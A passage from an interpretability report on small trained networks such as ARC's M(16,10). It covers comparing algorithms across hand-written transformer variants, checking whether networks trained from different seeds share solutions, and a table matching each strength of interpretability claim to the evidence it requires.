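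To test the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six transformers by hand that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, then made 100 variants of each. Four of the six sort the numbers first, and the other two use counting. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods but 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score can distinguish broad types of algorithm. Networks with the same interpretation scored significantly higher than those with different ones.

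The method would be hard to apply to M(16,10). It requires components that can change without affecting the answer, and Keane found that removing almost any neuron badly damages the network. Rescaling the neurons gives exact variants, but the comparison allows for linear changes to the hidden state, so these variants would count as almost identical to the original.

### Networks trained from different seeds

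ARC's account of M(16,10) comes from one training run. ARC says AlgZoo's official network of the same size is "probably fairly similar" but hasn't analysed it. Comparing the weights directly wouldn't show whether the two networks are similar, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Sixteen neurons can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and rescaling adds infinitely many more versions of the same network.

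A better test is to look for a feature that doesn't depend on order or scale, such as the self-connections of the pair of neurons that stores the running maximum and the product of the connections between them. A program could check all 240 ordered pairs in each of the five other networks for this feature, then check whether any matches receive little input from other neurons. If the pair appeared in all five, ARC's explanation of that part would probably apply to most networks trained in the same way.

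Evidence from other tasks suggests that whether networks find the same solution depends on how closely the solution is described. Networks with very different weights often share an arrangement of fixed points. But Qian and Pehlevan, and van Rossem and Saxe, got different solutions to the same task by changing the training conditions. Agreement across seeds is therefore evidence only about networks trained the same way.

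### Evidence for each strength of claim

This checklist starts with the four claims that introduced the report's methods, ordered from weakest to strongest. The last two claims concern more than a single explanation or network.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state contains a variable | A simple formula that predicts the variable on new inputs, and does better than the same kind of formula on an untrained network | A clear pattern in a plot |
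| The network uses the variable | A change to that part of the state that alters the answer as predicted, with a check for off-distribution states | A successful probe, or a drop in accuracy after removing a neuron |
| The network follows a particular algorithm | A derivation from the weights, or successful substitutions for every variable using a restricted map, with better scores than rival algorithms and copying nothing | Correct answers, or a high IIA without these comparisons |
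| The explanation is complete | A mechanistic estimate that matches sampling for the same computation across noisy or retrained copies, or a proof with a tight limit | One accurate estimate for one network |
| No rival explanation fits | A test that distinguishes the explanation from each serious rival | Failure to think of another explanation |
| Other trained networks work the same way | The same analysis on networks from several seeds, with a stated level of comparison | Similar accuracy |
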